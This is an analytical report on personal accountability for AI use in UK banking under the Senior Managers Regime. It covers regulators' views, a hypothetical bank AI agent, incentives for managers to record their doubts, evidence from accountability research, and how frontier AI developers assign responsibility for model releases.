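The PRA expects banks to make one senior manager responsible for the overall framework for managing model risk (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). The framework governs how the bank tests and monitors its models. That manager can therefore be accountable for poor testing standards without having decided to use a particular model with customers.

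In October 2025, David Geale of the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that under the regime "somebody is on the hook" when a firm uses AI. The chair, Meg Hillier, suggested that this primarily meant the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale agreed, but added that it could be the head of the business unit, depending on where the system was. This is a fair description of the rules, but it gives a bank little help in deciding which executive is accountable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats identifying the responsible senior managers as one of the first questions to settle, because many people may be involved.

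Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexity of the models their firms used. He thought the problem might be worst with models from outside suppliers. The 34% is less alarming for now because firms classed roughly 70% of their AI uses as low-impact, but this gap in understanding will matter more as firms move AI into lending decisions and customer service.

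Geale did not expect his supervisors to examine individual models, because "they are not coders". They ask what a firm designed a product to do, what happened to customers and which controls were in place. Firms that test their systems with the FCA before or during a launch get closer attention. Otherwise supervisors rely on the bank's evidence, and a bank that bought its model relies partly on the developer's evidence.

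### MPs ask for guidance

In its *15th Report*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach and called on them to run stress tests for market shocks that automated systems might cause. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), it also asked the FCA for guidance before the end of 2026. The MPs wanted the FCA to explain what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and what level of understanding it expects from the senior managers in charge of such systems.

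The request about understanding concerns the hardest part of the reasonable steps test for AI, which is the adequate explanation a non-expert manager should ask for. Even the developer of a large language model usually cannot explain exactly why it gave one answer and not another. An adequate explanation would instead have to cover things like how often the system goes wrong, in which situations, and what stops a mistake from reaching a customer. A senior manager can understand these without knowing how to build a model.

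The Committee published the replies on 16 April. The Treasury shared its view that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the Bank and the FCA agreed to take steps, and that Hillier credited the Bank with "grasping the nettle to some extent".

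For managers, the most useful promise is an FCA guide to good and poor practice in using AI. Slaughter and May (*What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*) and A&O Shearman (*Report issued by the Mills Review*) expected it later in 2026, which would fit the Committee's deadline. Examples of what other firms did well would help a manager decide what to ask for, though following them is unlikely to provide a safe harbour.

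### Reasonable steps when the system acts by itself

While the Committee was waiting for its replies, Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, was studying how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA's board had asked him to do so, and he drew on 140 written submissions. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published on 6 July, divides uses of AI into five levels according to the role that remains for a human:

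| Human role | What the AI does | How Mills rates the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the human | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder |
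| Observer | Acts within set limits while the human monitors | A pressure point, because it is hard to prove meaningful human control |

No firm told Mills that the regime's model of accountability should change, and he agrees that it still applies. He worries about the last two levels, where opaque systems whose behaviour drifts over time could, without guidance, make it hard for a regulator to find the person who was responsible in practice and for that person to exercise real control.

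Mills describes accountability at the observer level as clear but "harder to exercise", which may be too optimistic. If no competent manager could have detected a fault, the person named in the bank's documents has not failed to take reasonable steps and cannot be held accountable for it. That would be fair to the manager, but it would weaken the regime's deterrent effect on the launches where oversight is hardest.

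Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and that it expect firms to prove more about their controls. He wants firms to keep testing systems after launch, with controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits and a process for responding. He doubts that a single validation before launch works well for general-purpose models. More than 20 frontier models came out while he was working on the Review, so a bank may be using a newer model within months of testing one.

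TSB's executives signed their attestations once, just before the migration. For an AI system, a good reasonable steps file would need dated evidence from the months after launch, including what the manager overseeing the system did when its results got worse.

Mills expects that future models may be easier to understand and that better assurance tools could help managers check them, including models from outside suppliers. Neither forecast helps a manager who has to approve a launch this year. His recommendations also do not yet add to any manager's duties, because they are addressed to the FCA's board, which can decline them.

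### A bank launches an agent built on a bought-in model

Suppose a mid-sized British bank buys access to a general-purpose model and builds a customer service agent on it. The agent answers questions about loans and overdrafts, moves money between a customer's own accounts and changes payment dates. From the first day, staff observe the agent but do not read its answers before customers do.

At least four senior managers have some responsibility for it:

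| Senior manager | Likely responsibility |
|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | The service itself and how it treats customers |
| Chief operations officer | The technology, and probably compliance with the outsourcing rules |
| Chief risk officer | Probably the framework for model risk |
| Chief executive | The running of the whole bank |

The head of retail banking is the best choice to answer for the launch, because she decides what the agent may do and can withdraw it. The bank could add the launch to her statement of responsibilities as a specific project. But if her business is too small for the "key business area" role, she will hold SMF18 and cannot take the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing. A colleague would keep that responsibility, and she would depend on him for the contract with the developer.

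She can check some things about the agent herself, but for others she has to trust the developer:

| What she needs to know | How she can find out |
|---|---|
| Can the agent move money it should not? | The bank's own software can enforce the limits, and her staff can test them |
| Does it describe the bank's products correctly? | Test conversations, samples of real ones, complaints |
| Can a customer trick it into ignoring its instructions? | She can hire people to try, but the developer may know of weaknesses they miss |
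| Has the developer changed the model? | The contract can require notice, and repeated tests may reveal a change |
| Which of the developer's own tests did the model fail? | The developer's word |
| What went wrong when other companies used it? | Mostly the developer's word |

Even the checks the senior manager controls have limits. If her staff run 2,000 test conversations and find no serious errors, then by a standard statistical rule they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. An AI agent handling 500,000 conversations a month could still make up to about 750 serious errors in that time. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model stays the same. If the developer replaces the model, her staff have to repeat the tests.

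Respondents to DP5/22 complained that outside suppliers do not always provide enough information for a firm to govern their products, and that some firms lack the expertise to investigate the products themselves. A mid-sized bank may also have little bargaining power with a large developer. If the developer refuses to share its failed tests, the head of retail banking can record the refusal and launch anyway, but that leaves a record that she knew what was missing. The better response is to limit the agent's role, which she could do by keeping it away from customers in debt, requiring a member of staff to approve payment changes, or starting with a few thousand customers.

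Suppose she launches the full service. In the third month the developer updates the model, and the agent starts telling customers that a missed loan payment will not affect their credit record. The bank finds out six weeks later from complaints. An investigator would want to know whether she had arranged regular tests, whether anybody had told her about the update, and why an agent she could not fully check was advising people about debt. If she arranged weekly tests that a competent manager would have thought sufficient, and they missed the error, she has a good defence. If she relied on the developer's letter describing the model as safe, her position is much like that of Carlos Abarca, who relied on a supplier's letter at TSB.

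The fault may have started at the developer, but nobody there has an equivalent duty under the regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. Designation does not make anybody at the supplier a senior manager, and the bank still has to manage its own risks.

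A reasonable argument for this division is that the bank chose to put the model in front of its customers and knows far more than the developer about what they need. But the person at the developer who knew about the failed tests risks nothing under the regime by leaving them out of the documents the bank receives, and the bank manager who does face a penalty never learns of the failures.

### Are the existing rules enough?

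The FCA considers that relying on the regime and on its consumer protection rules "has been critical" to keeping pace with AI. Geale told MPs that prescriptive rules would miss things because the technology moves so fast. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that firms know what the regulators expect of them and that a new technology does not change those expectations. Mills argues that if firms race to adopt AI, some may treat fines as a cost of growth, and that personal accountability makes this harder for the people in charge.

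Managers are less sure what would count in their favour. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that respondents called for no AI-specific rule changes, but describes the application of "reasonable steps" as an open question. Most respondents to DP5/22 had wanted practical guidance on it by 2023, and firms were still asking Mills for clarity in 2026. It is in firms' interest both to avoid new rules and to know in advance what will protect them. Their uncertainty is still reasonable, because the principle covers AI but does not specify how much evidence an investigator will expect from a manager about a model that somebody else built.

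The FCA could answer that by publishing worked examples, without the kind of checklist Andrew Bailey feared in 2015. The examples could show when a new version of a model needs fresh tests and what a competent manager does when the developer will not answer a question. Abarca's fine is of limited help here because his supplier was TSB's sister company, so he could have asked for more and probably got it.

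## Whether personal accountability makes people write down their doubts

A senior manager who does not know what evidence an investigator will expect also has to decide whether to record her doubts. Suppose the head of retail banking suspects, a week before her bank launches its AI customer service agent, that her staff have not properly tested what it tells people about missed loan payments. She can write down her suspicion and what she did about it, or she can only mention it to a colleague and leave it out of the file.

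### What a written doubt costs

If the launch goes well, probably nobody will read the file. If it goes badly, she will face a penalty, which here means all her losses, including a fine, a lost bonus and lost job prospects. The size of the penalty depends on what she did with the doubt. The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Symbol | What she did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
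| R | Recorded the doubt and answered it | 10 from a lenient regulator, 40 from a harsh one |
| U | Hid the doubt, and it came to light | 50 |
| N | Hid the doubt, and it never came to light | 5 |

N is above zero because the launch failed in her area and some of the blame will reach her anyway.

Let s be the chance that a hidden doubt comes to light, perhaps through an old email or a colleague's evidence. If she hides the doubt, her expected penalty is sU + (1 − s)N. If she records it, the penalty is R. Recording is therefore the cheaper choice when

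s > (R − N) / (U − N)

With a lenient regulator, the threshold probability of discovery is 5/45, or 0.11, so a manager should record her doubt even if she thinks there is only a one in eight chance of discovery. With a harsh regulator, the threshold is 35/45, or 0.78, so a manager who thinks discovery is more likely than not could still do better by not recording her doubt.

The simplest way to get managers to write down their doubts is therefore to punish a recorded and answered doubt much less than a hidden one. Harsher penalties for hiding doubts can also work. If R stays at 40 and U rises from 50 to 200, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.18. But managers would have to believe they would face the higher penalty. The FCA has banned people who deceived it, but a doubt kept inside the bank is harder to find, and hiding it is harder to classify as deceit.

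A regulator can also raise N, which is low when investigators take a thin file to mean there was nothing to know. If they instead count the lack of recorded questions against the manager, N rises, and once it equals R she gains nothing by hiding a doubt.

If any written doubt reduced a manager's penalty, careful managers would write many before every launch, mostly generic ones such as "we cannot exclude all errors", and an important one would be hard to find. The reduction should depend on the doubt being specific and on the manager having answered it by ordering more tests, limiting the launch or explaining why she accepted the risk.

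If she wrote the doubt down and then ignored it, her penalty might be close to U. That seems right, but it gives a manager with no time or authority to act on a doubt the strongest reason to leave it out, and those are often the doubts a later reader would most want to see.

### Managers who would rather not know

The formula leaves out a good deal, above all the manager who makes sure that she never has a doubt to record. She can ask for two-page summaries, or tell her staff that she wants solutions and not problems. Let K be her penalty if the launch fails and she never asked. If hidden doubts have a 30% chance of coming to light, hiding one costs her 18.5 on average, and she has three options to compare:

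| K | R | Record the doubt | Hide the doubt | Never ask | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 18.5 | 5 | Never ask |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 18.5 | 20 | Ask, and record the answer |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 18.5 | 20 | Ask, and hide the answer |

In the top row, leniency towards recorded doubts achieves nothing, because managers are still safer staying ignorant. In the bottom row, the regulator is tough on both ignorance and recorded doubts, so managers inform themselves well but leave their doubts out of the files. Managers record their doubts candidly only in the middle row.

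UK law partly addresses this, since both regulators consider what a manager should have known as well as what she knew, so K is above zero. But to apply that standard, an investigator has to show that a competent manager would have asked, and a manager who has trained her staff to keep bad news from her leaves little evidence of what there was to ask about.

The formula also applies only if the launch fails, and most don't. Suppose one in a hundred does. With a lenient regulator and s at 0.3, recording her doubt saves her 8.5 units in that one case, an average of 0.085 units per launch. If the written doubt annoys her colleagues or delays the launch, and that harms her by even 0.1 units each time, she is better off staying silent. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the penalties, and a regulator can do little about it.

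Some of the omitted factors instead encourage people to write down their doubts. A written doubt may lead somebody to repair the fault, which makes the failure less likely, and many people write down their doubts because they think they should. Hiding a doubt is also riskier when colleagues know about it. If five people know, and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing it, s is about 0.41.

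The person with the doubt is often a tester whom no regulator would fine, but who fears her manager's reaction. Naming the manager as accountable affects her only indirectly, by giving the manager a reason either to welcome the doubt or to keep it out of writing.

### What experiments can tell us

The formula assumes that people calculate. Psychologists have instead studied how people behave when they expect to have to justify a judgement to others, which is what they usually mean by accountability. The standard review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability reduces some biases, leaves others unchanged and makes some worse.

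According to Lerner and Tetlock, people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, wants to hear how they reached the judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

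A regulator fits the description of the helpful audience fairly well, but the chief executive who has announced the launch date does not, and the head of retail banking sees him every day. She is also likely to write her justification after backing the launch in several meetings, which is about the worst time to write it.

Lerner and Tetlock also asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. If it mainly changes what people say, naming a manager could produce better-argued release records that are no closer to what their writers believed.

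The audience's wishes can influence a written judgement. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates worked through a simulated office in-tray and watched videotaped staff over two sessions, then rated the staff's performance. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately than those who did not. But accountable students gave higher ratings when the experimenters told them that earlier ratings had been too low. Having to write a justification therefore helped until someone hinted at the preferred answer, and people who approve launches often hear such hints.

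*Do the Right Thing*, an article on accountability among managers, comes closer to real working life with a simulated meeting about advertising copy, attended by account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was socially acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. This is a mild form of defensive behaviour, in which people select what to emphasise without lying. I would expect the same from a product team whose director wants good news, although advertising copy is more a matter of taste than a test result is.

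The duty of responsibility judges managers by the steps they took, so it also matters whether people do better when judged on their reasoning or on their results. In one ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning were better at passing on knowledge that improved the forecasts of people who observed them.

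This is mildly encouraging for a regime that asks managers to show how they reached a decision, because the record is meant to inform people who were absent. But the comparison is loose, since forecasters answer many questions and soon find out whether they were right, while a bank launches a major new service every few years. Nobody in these experiments risked their career over what they wrote, either. The students and advertising staff chose what to say about other people's work, and nobody tested whether they would write down a doubt that a regulator could later use against them.

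### What UK managers reported

Field studies involve people with real careers at risk, but they seldom include a review of the files. Naming a manager might have three separate effects. It might clarify who answers for what, lead firms to produce more documents or better organised ones, and make staff more candid about their doubts in those documents. A bank can easily make progress on the first two while its documents become less candid.

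The earliest reports from the UK described bankers trying to avoid accountability. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*, written as the regime began in March 2016, cited legal and compliance experts who said that some bankers were turning down senior roles and that some influential ones were playing down their importance. Six months later, Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that existing staff were acting more defensively. Lawyers and compliance advisers mostly hear from worried people, so these accounts probably exaggerate how common the behaviour was. They do identify a problem that a firm's files would not reveal, because a banker who understates his role makes the record inaccurate before anyone has taken a decision.

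The FCA's 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* examined how the regime was working in banks, drawing on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms and discussions with trade associations and regulators' staff. Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and were reluctant to say what good practice looked like. Some firms described a culture of fear in the early days, which had largely gone by 2019. There was also evidence that firms had tightened their approval of new products.

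The stocktake's closest evidence on candour is that all the firms told the FCA about their work to make it safe for staff to speak up. This covers only what the firms were trying to do, and the interviewers did not check the answers against documents. An interviewee would also have needed courage to tell the FCA that her colleagues kept their doubts out of the minutes.

The largest survey is in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part in early 2020, and 120 replied. The questionnaire had one part for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at the firm and another for the department that ran it. The PRA also surveyed its own supervisors, held interviews and reviewed the data it already had.

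| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the regime improved behaviour in the industry? | 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said yes |
| Has it improved your own working practices and those of close colleagues? | 83% of senior managers said yes |
| Has it improved handovers between senior staff? | 94% of firms said yes |
| Has it improved whistleblowing procedures? | 47% of firms said yes |
| Has it made the industry more averse to risk? | Half of firms said yes |

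Senior managers were more likely to see improvement in the industry than in themselves. Some who saw no change said their firms had already taken individual accountability seriously, which may be true.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the PRA's sample of 120 covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms it regulated. That would be large enough if the replies were frank. The bigger problem is that the PRA was asking people it supervises whether a regime they had introduced had worked. The PRA itself advised caution for a similar reason. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because discussing compliance with the regime was sensitive. People who are unwilling to be named when discussing the rules may well also hesitate to sign a written doubt about a product.

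The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveys bank employees each year. The PRA reports that the proportion who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is more persuasive than the leaders' own assessments because it comes from their staff. But the survey's membership grew over those years, which makes the two figures harder to compare. Most firms in the FCA's stocktake had also begun to work on their culture before the regime started, so some of the rise may be due to those earlier efforts.

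Some firms told the PRA that they had become more risk-averse partly because they did not know what the regulators expected them to document. These managers did not know R in the formula. A cautious person who has to guess R will guess high, and will then write less, or write only what a lawyer has approved.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that managers had become more cautious and more aware of their individual responsibility, but there was less evidence that other staff had changed. This weakens the case that personal accountability leads to candid records, because those other staff are usually the first to have doubts.

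In 2023 the Treasury issued a call for evidence on the regime, and the regulators published a discussion paper alongside it. Respondents mostly asked for changes. The Association of Financial Mutuals, a trade body for mutual insurers and similar firms, supported the regime's aims and opposed wholesale change in its *AFM response to PRA and FCA on SMCR* (2023), but complained of continuing problems with approvals. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) responds to the feedback with measures to cut the regime's burden, which have little to do with what managers write before a launch.

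### Clearer files and more lawyers

For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), Eleanore Hickman and Alan Brener interviewed people who had introduced the regime or were personally subject to it. All the participants appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about whether culture and professionalism had. They also had the impression that firms had worked extremely hard on the regime in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

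In an earlier summary, *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) say more about the drawbacks. Some interviewees described managers who felt they had to "lawyer up" or had a "cover your back" mentality. Others thought people now made decisions more conscientiously and documented them more clearly.

These accounts do not contradict each other. A lawyer is quite good at making a document clear, but she will also take out the sentence beginning "I have a bad feeling about". An interviewee could truthfully say that the resulting file is better organised and easier to follow, even though it contains less of what the manager thought. The agreement about better documentation is therefore good evidence that the documents improved, but very weak evidence that managers were candid in them.

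*The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022), a law article that analyses the regime through theories of organisational culture, warns that rigid enforcement and box-ticking could encourage the wrong kind of culture. American bank supervision may be an example. Open Banker's *Good Intentions — Bad Results*, an opinion piece about different rules, complains that supervisors' demands led to an explosion of documents about process and to committee minutes that were almost transcripts. Such detailed minutes may not make people more candid, because people who know that every word will be recorded tend to have the real conversation before the meeting.

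### Employment references under the regime

The regime already requires employers to write references in which candour can hurt the author. Before appointing a senior manager, a firm must obtain references on the person's conduct from every relevant employer of the past six years. This is meant to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between firms.

According to Hickman and Brener, interviewees with legal expertise worried that people would sue over negative references. Some firms therefore wrote overcautious references or gave vague, non-committal endorsements. In the FCA's stocktake, most firms said the industry still needed to improve the quality and timeliness of references. The PRA received more positive answers, with 85% of firms saying the references they received were mostly or always good enough to judge a candidate, although only about a quarter of banks and 15% of insurers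 chose "always".

This is the best field evidence on candour that the regime has produced, and it fits the formula. A frank reference may lead to a lawsuit, so R is high. A vague one rarely has consequences for its author, so s is low. The rule required firms to write references but could not make them candid. I expect the effect to be weaker for an AI launch, because an AI customer service agent cannot sue someone who doubts it, though the colleague who built it can make work unpleasant for that person.

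### Australia's regime for bankers

Researchers have also studied named executives in Australia under the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which began in mid-2018 and has since been replaced by the Financial Accountability Regime. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) used a survey and 41 interviews with accountable executives and the people who reported to them, at 15 organisations. The paper found that executives felt more accountable and behaved more diligently, which it links to slower, more deliberate thinking.

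*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) cites bankers who reported that decisions got made and problems got solved. Senior managers consulted their risk and compliance colleagues more, and there was less groupthink in committees because members knew that individuals would be held accountable. The drawback they mentioned most often was the work of documenting reasonable steps. There was little sign of excessive fear.

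Less groupthink is a promising result for candour, since disagreement voiced in a meeting can be minuted. The interviews did not establish whether the minutes recorded it. Executives who dissent in a meeting may still prefer bland minutes, particularly if the decision went against them.

The Australian results are also hard to attribute to the naming of executives. A public inquiry into misconduct by banks was under way at about the same time. When a money-laundering scandal hit the bank Westpac in late 2019, its competitors reviewed their controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh believes that the regime amplified their reaction, which is plausible, but there was no group of similar banks outside the regime to compare them with. The regulator had brought no enforcement cases under the regime by early 2021, and executives risked no personal fines, so we may learn little from their lack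 of fear about how managers would behave if they faced a larger penalty.

Sheedy argues in *Before the horse has bolted* that accountability counters overconfidence. If so, naming executives should give them more doubts, and the number of recorded doubts could rise even if people were no more candid about each one.

The studies measured the three outcomes very unevenly:

| Study | Clearer roles | More or better documents | More candid documents |
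|---|---|---|---|
| FCA stocktake | Yes, from interviews | Partly, through tighter approval of products | Not measured |
| PRA evaluation | Yes, from a survey | Partly, through handovers | Not measured |
| UK Finance survey, in Mondaq | Greater sense of responsibility | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hickman and Brener | Yes, from interviews | Yes, from interviews | Not measured, but some defensive behaviour |
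| Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh | Yes, from a survey and interviews | More work on documents | Not measured |

### Measures that do not rely on opinions

Unlike interview answers, banks' share prices and losses are not distorted by people's wish to look good. No published econometric study appears to isolate the effect of the Senior Managers Regime on how much risk banks take. The nearest work concerns pay. For almost a decade, UK rules limited bankers' bonuses relative to their salaries, until the PRA and the FCA removed the limit in October 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) summarises research on the change. Strict regulation may prevent larger bonuses from having much effect on the risk of extreme losses, but the bonuses can still encourage managers to take risks that rise and fall with the whole market.

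The Senior Managers Regime was in force both before and after that change, so the research cannot show the regime's effect. Even a good study of bank risk would be only indirect evidence of whether managers record their doubts. A bank could take less risk because its managers discussed their doubts frankly in private without writing them down.

The United States requires executives to sign something more specific. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, as far as they know, its annual and quarterly reports contain no materially untrue statements. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud involving management. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison,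 or twenty if the false certification was wilful.

The Act's drafters anticipated executives who would rather not know about problems. Signatories must certify that they have designed controls that bring important information to them, so if a bad reporting system keeps them ignorant, that failure falls within what they certified. A criminal conviction still requires proof of knowledge. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Former finance chiefs who had admitted their part in the accounting fraud testified against him, but he denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

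Researchers can judge certified accounts by whether companies later have to correct them, or by how investors react to the signatures. These methods measure accuracy and investor trust, but not whether a finance chief who thought an estimate was optimistic said so in writing. Accounts are also easier to check afterwards than launch decisions, because accountants can recalculate a revenue figure but have no similar way to establish how worried a tester was before a launch.

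The duty to report weak controls to the auditors is the part of the Act most worth copying. It requires the executive to disclose a known weakness to a particular reader at a particular time, which is easier to check than a general promise of honesty.

### How somebody could measure candour

To find out whether named accountability makes people more candid in approval files, researchers would have to know what those people thought before the file was finished. On the day a bank approves a launch, they could ask each tester for a private estimate of the chance of a serious failure in the first six months. They would keep the answers sealed and later compare them with the file. If most of the testers had put the chance at one in five and the file called the risk low, the file would not be an honest record of their views, however well it was written.

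With enough launches, researchers could compare those where one person was accountable for the decision with those where a committee was. Firms would have to agree to the study, and testers would need a convincing promise that neither their managers nor a regulator could obtain their individual answers. Without that promise, testers would leave their doubts out of their answers, just as they leave them out of the file.

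## Who answers for a model release at frontier AI developers

When a launch goes wrong at a British bank, the regulator can consult a document that names the person responsible. No law requires frontier AI developers to give a regulator or the public a comparable document. The nearest substitute is the safety framework each developer writes for itself, which usually covers who advises on a release and who approves it.

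### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI has published one of the more detailed procedures, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Staff test every covered model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel from several parts of the company, which can recommend the release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

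"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive "or a person designated by them", makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) described the board's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

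OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than the one at TSB, where the whole board voted. But OpenAI's chief executive could designate a different person for each model, and the company does not commit to telling outsiders who that person was.

OpenAI's promises to keep records have a similar gap. The company undertakes to document the reports its advisory group receives, and the group's decision and reasoning. It makes no equivalent promise about leadership's deliberations, although it will publish its reasoning for decisions on major releases. If the chief executive overruled the group, the group's advice should therefore be on file, and employees could request a summary, within limits for highly sensitive information. The public would read the company's reasons but might never learn that its advisers had disagreed.

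In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as explaining how its practices fit Californian and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). Staff must write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The second requirement is useful because staff have to specify in advance what would change their minds. But the section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code, whereas the Senior Managers Regime would require a British bank to name a person.

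OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 procedure, which it had expected to update before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the procedure because a model called Astra had come close to that level for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

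By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every covered release. The wording may be looser only because there are more decisions to review, since the new reviews also cover models that never leave the company. The next version of the framework should state whether the group's review is required, because if it is optional, some decisions may have no record of the group's advice.

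### Anthropic's responsible officer

Anthropic came closer to naming the people responsible. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was far enough below the company's danger thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan held the post, so outsiders could identify both people responsible for that decision.

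Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Many of the changes concern checks on the company's own reports. According to Anthropic (2026), it now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. The trustees also get regular briefings.

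The company has sometimes published its own failings. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. A company that chooses which faults to publish will find it easier to admit small ones, but this one had already disclosed the weak techniques in its internal report, as it should in an honest record.

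In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers have more reason to ask who made a decision when it depends on judgement.

### Seven developers compared

The other large developers mostly assign the decision to a role or a group. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Developers have been revising these documents about once a year, so the details may have changed.

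| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Person, role or group? | What staff write for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Role | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the group's reasoning |
| Anthropic (2025) | Authors of the capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Roles, with the officer's name announced separately | Capability report with recommendations |
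| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | The appropriate governance body, such as an internal safety council | Group | Safety case for models that reach a threshold |
| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | Group | Assessment of remaining risk |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess capabilities | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Roles | Assessments and a recommendation |
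| Amazon | Evaluation teams | Senior leadership | Group | Reports on thresholds and safeguards |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear, though "risk owners" answer for particular dangers | Roles | Test results |

It is reasonable for a framework to leave out names, because it outlasts the people who work under it. The Senior Managers Regime puts the name in a separate document that changes with the job. Naming a role can also be enough if only one person holds it, because anyone can find out who the chief executive of OpenAI is. "Senior leadership" and "a leadership team" are much worse, because they let executives argue that everyone was party to a decision and so no individual is to blame. The Parliamentary Commission complained about this argument, calling it the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence.

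### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in dividing up responsibility. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company assigns four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Managers who run the relevant business, such as a head of research or of product, take ownership, while at least one executive who doesn't run that business is responsible for monitoring. Banks are familiar with this separation, which was missing at Wyelands.

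The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it accepted the risks and how it decided to go ahead. No individual has to vouch for the report.

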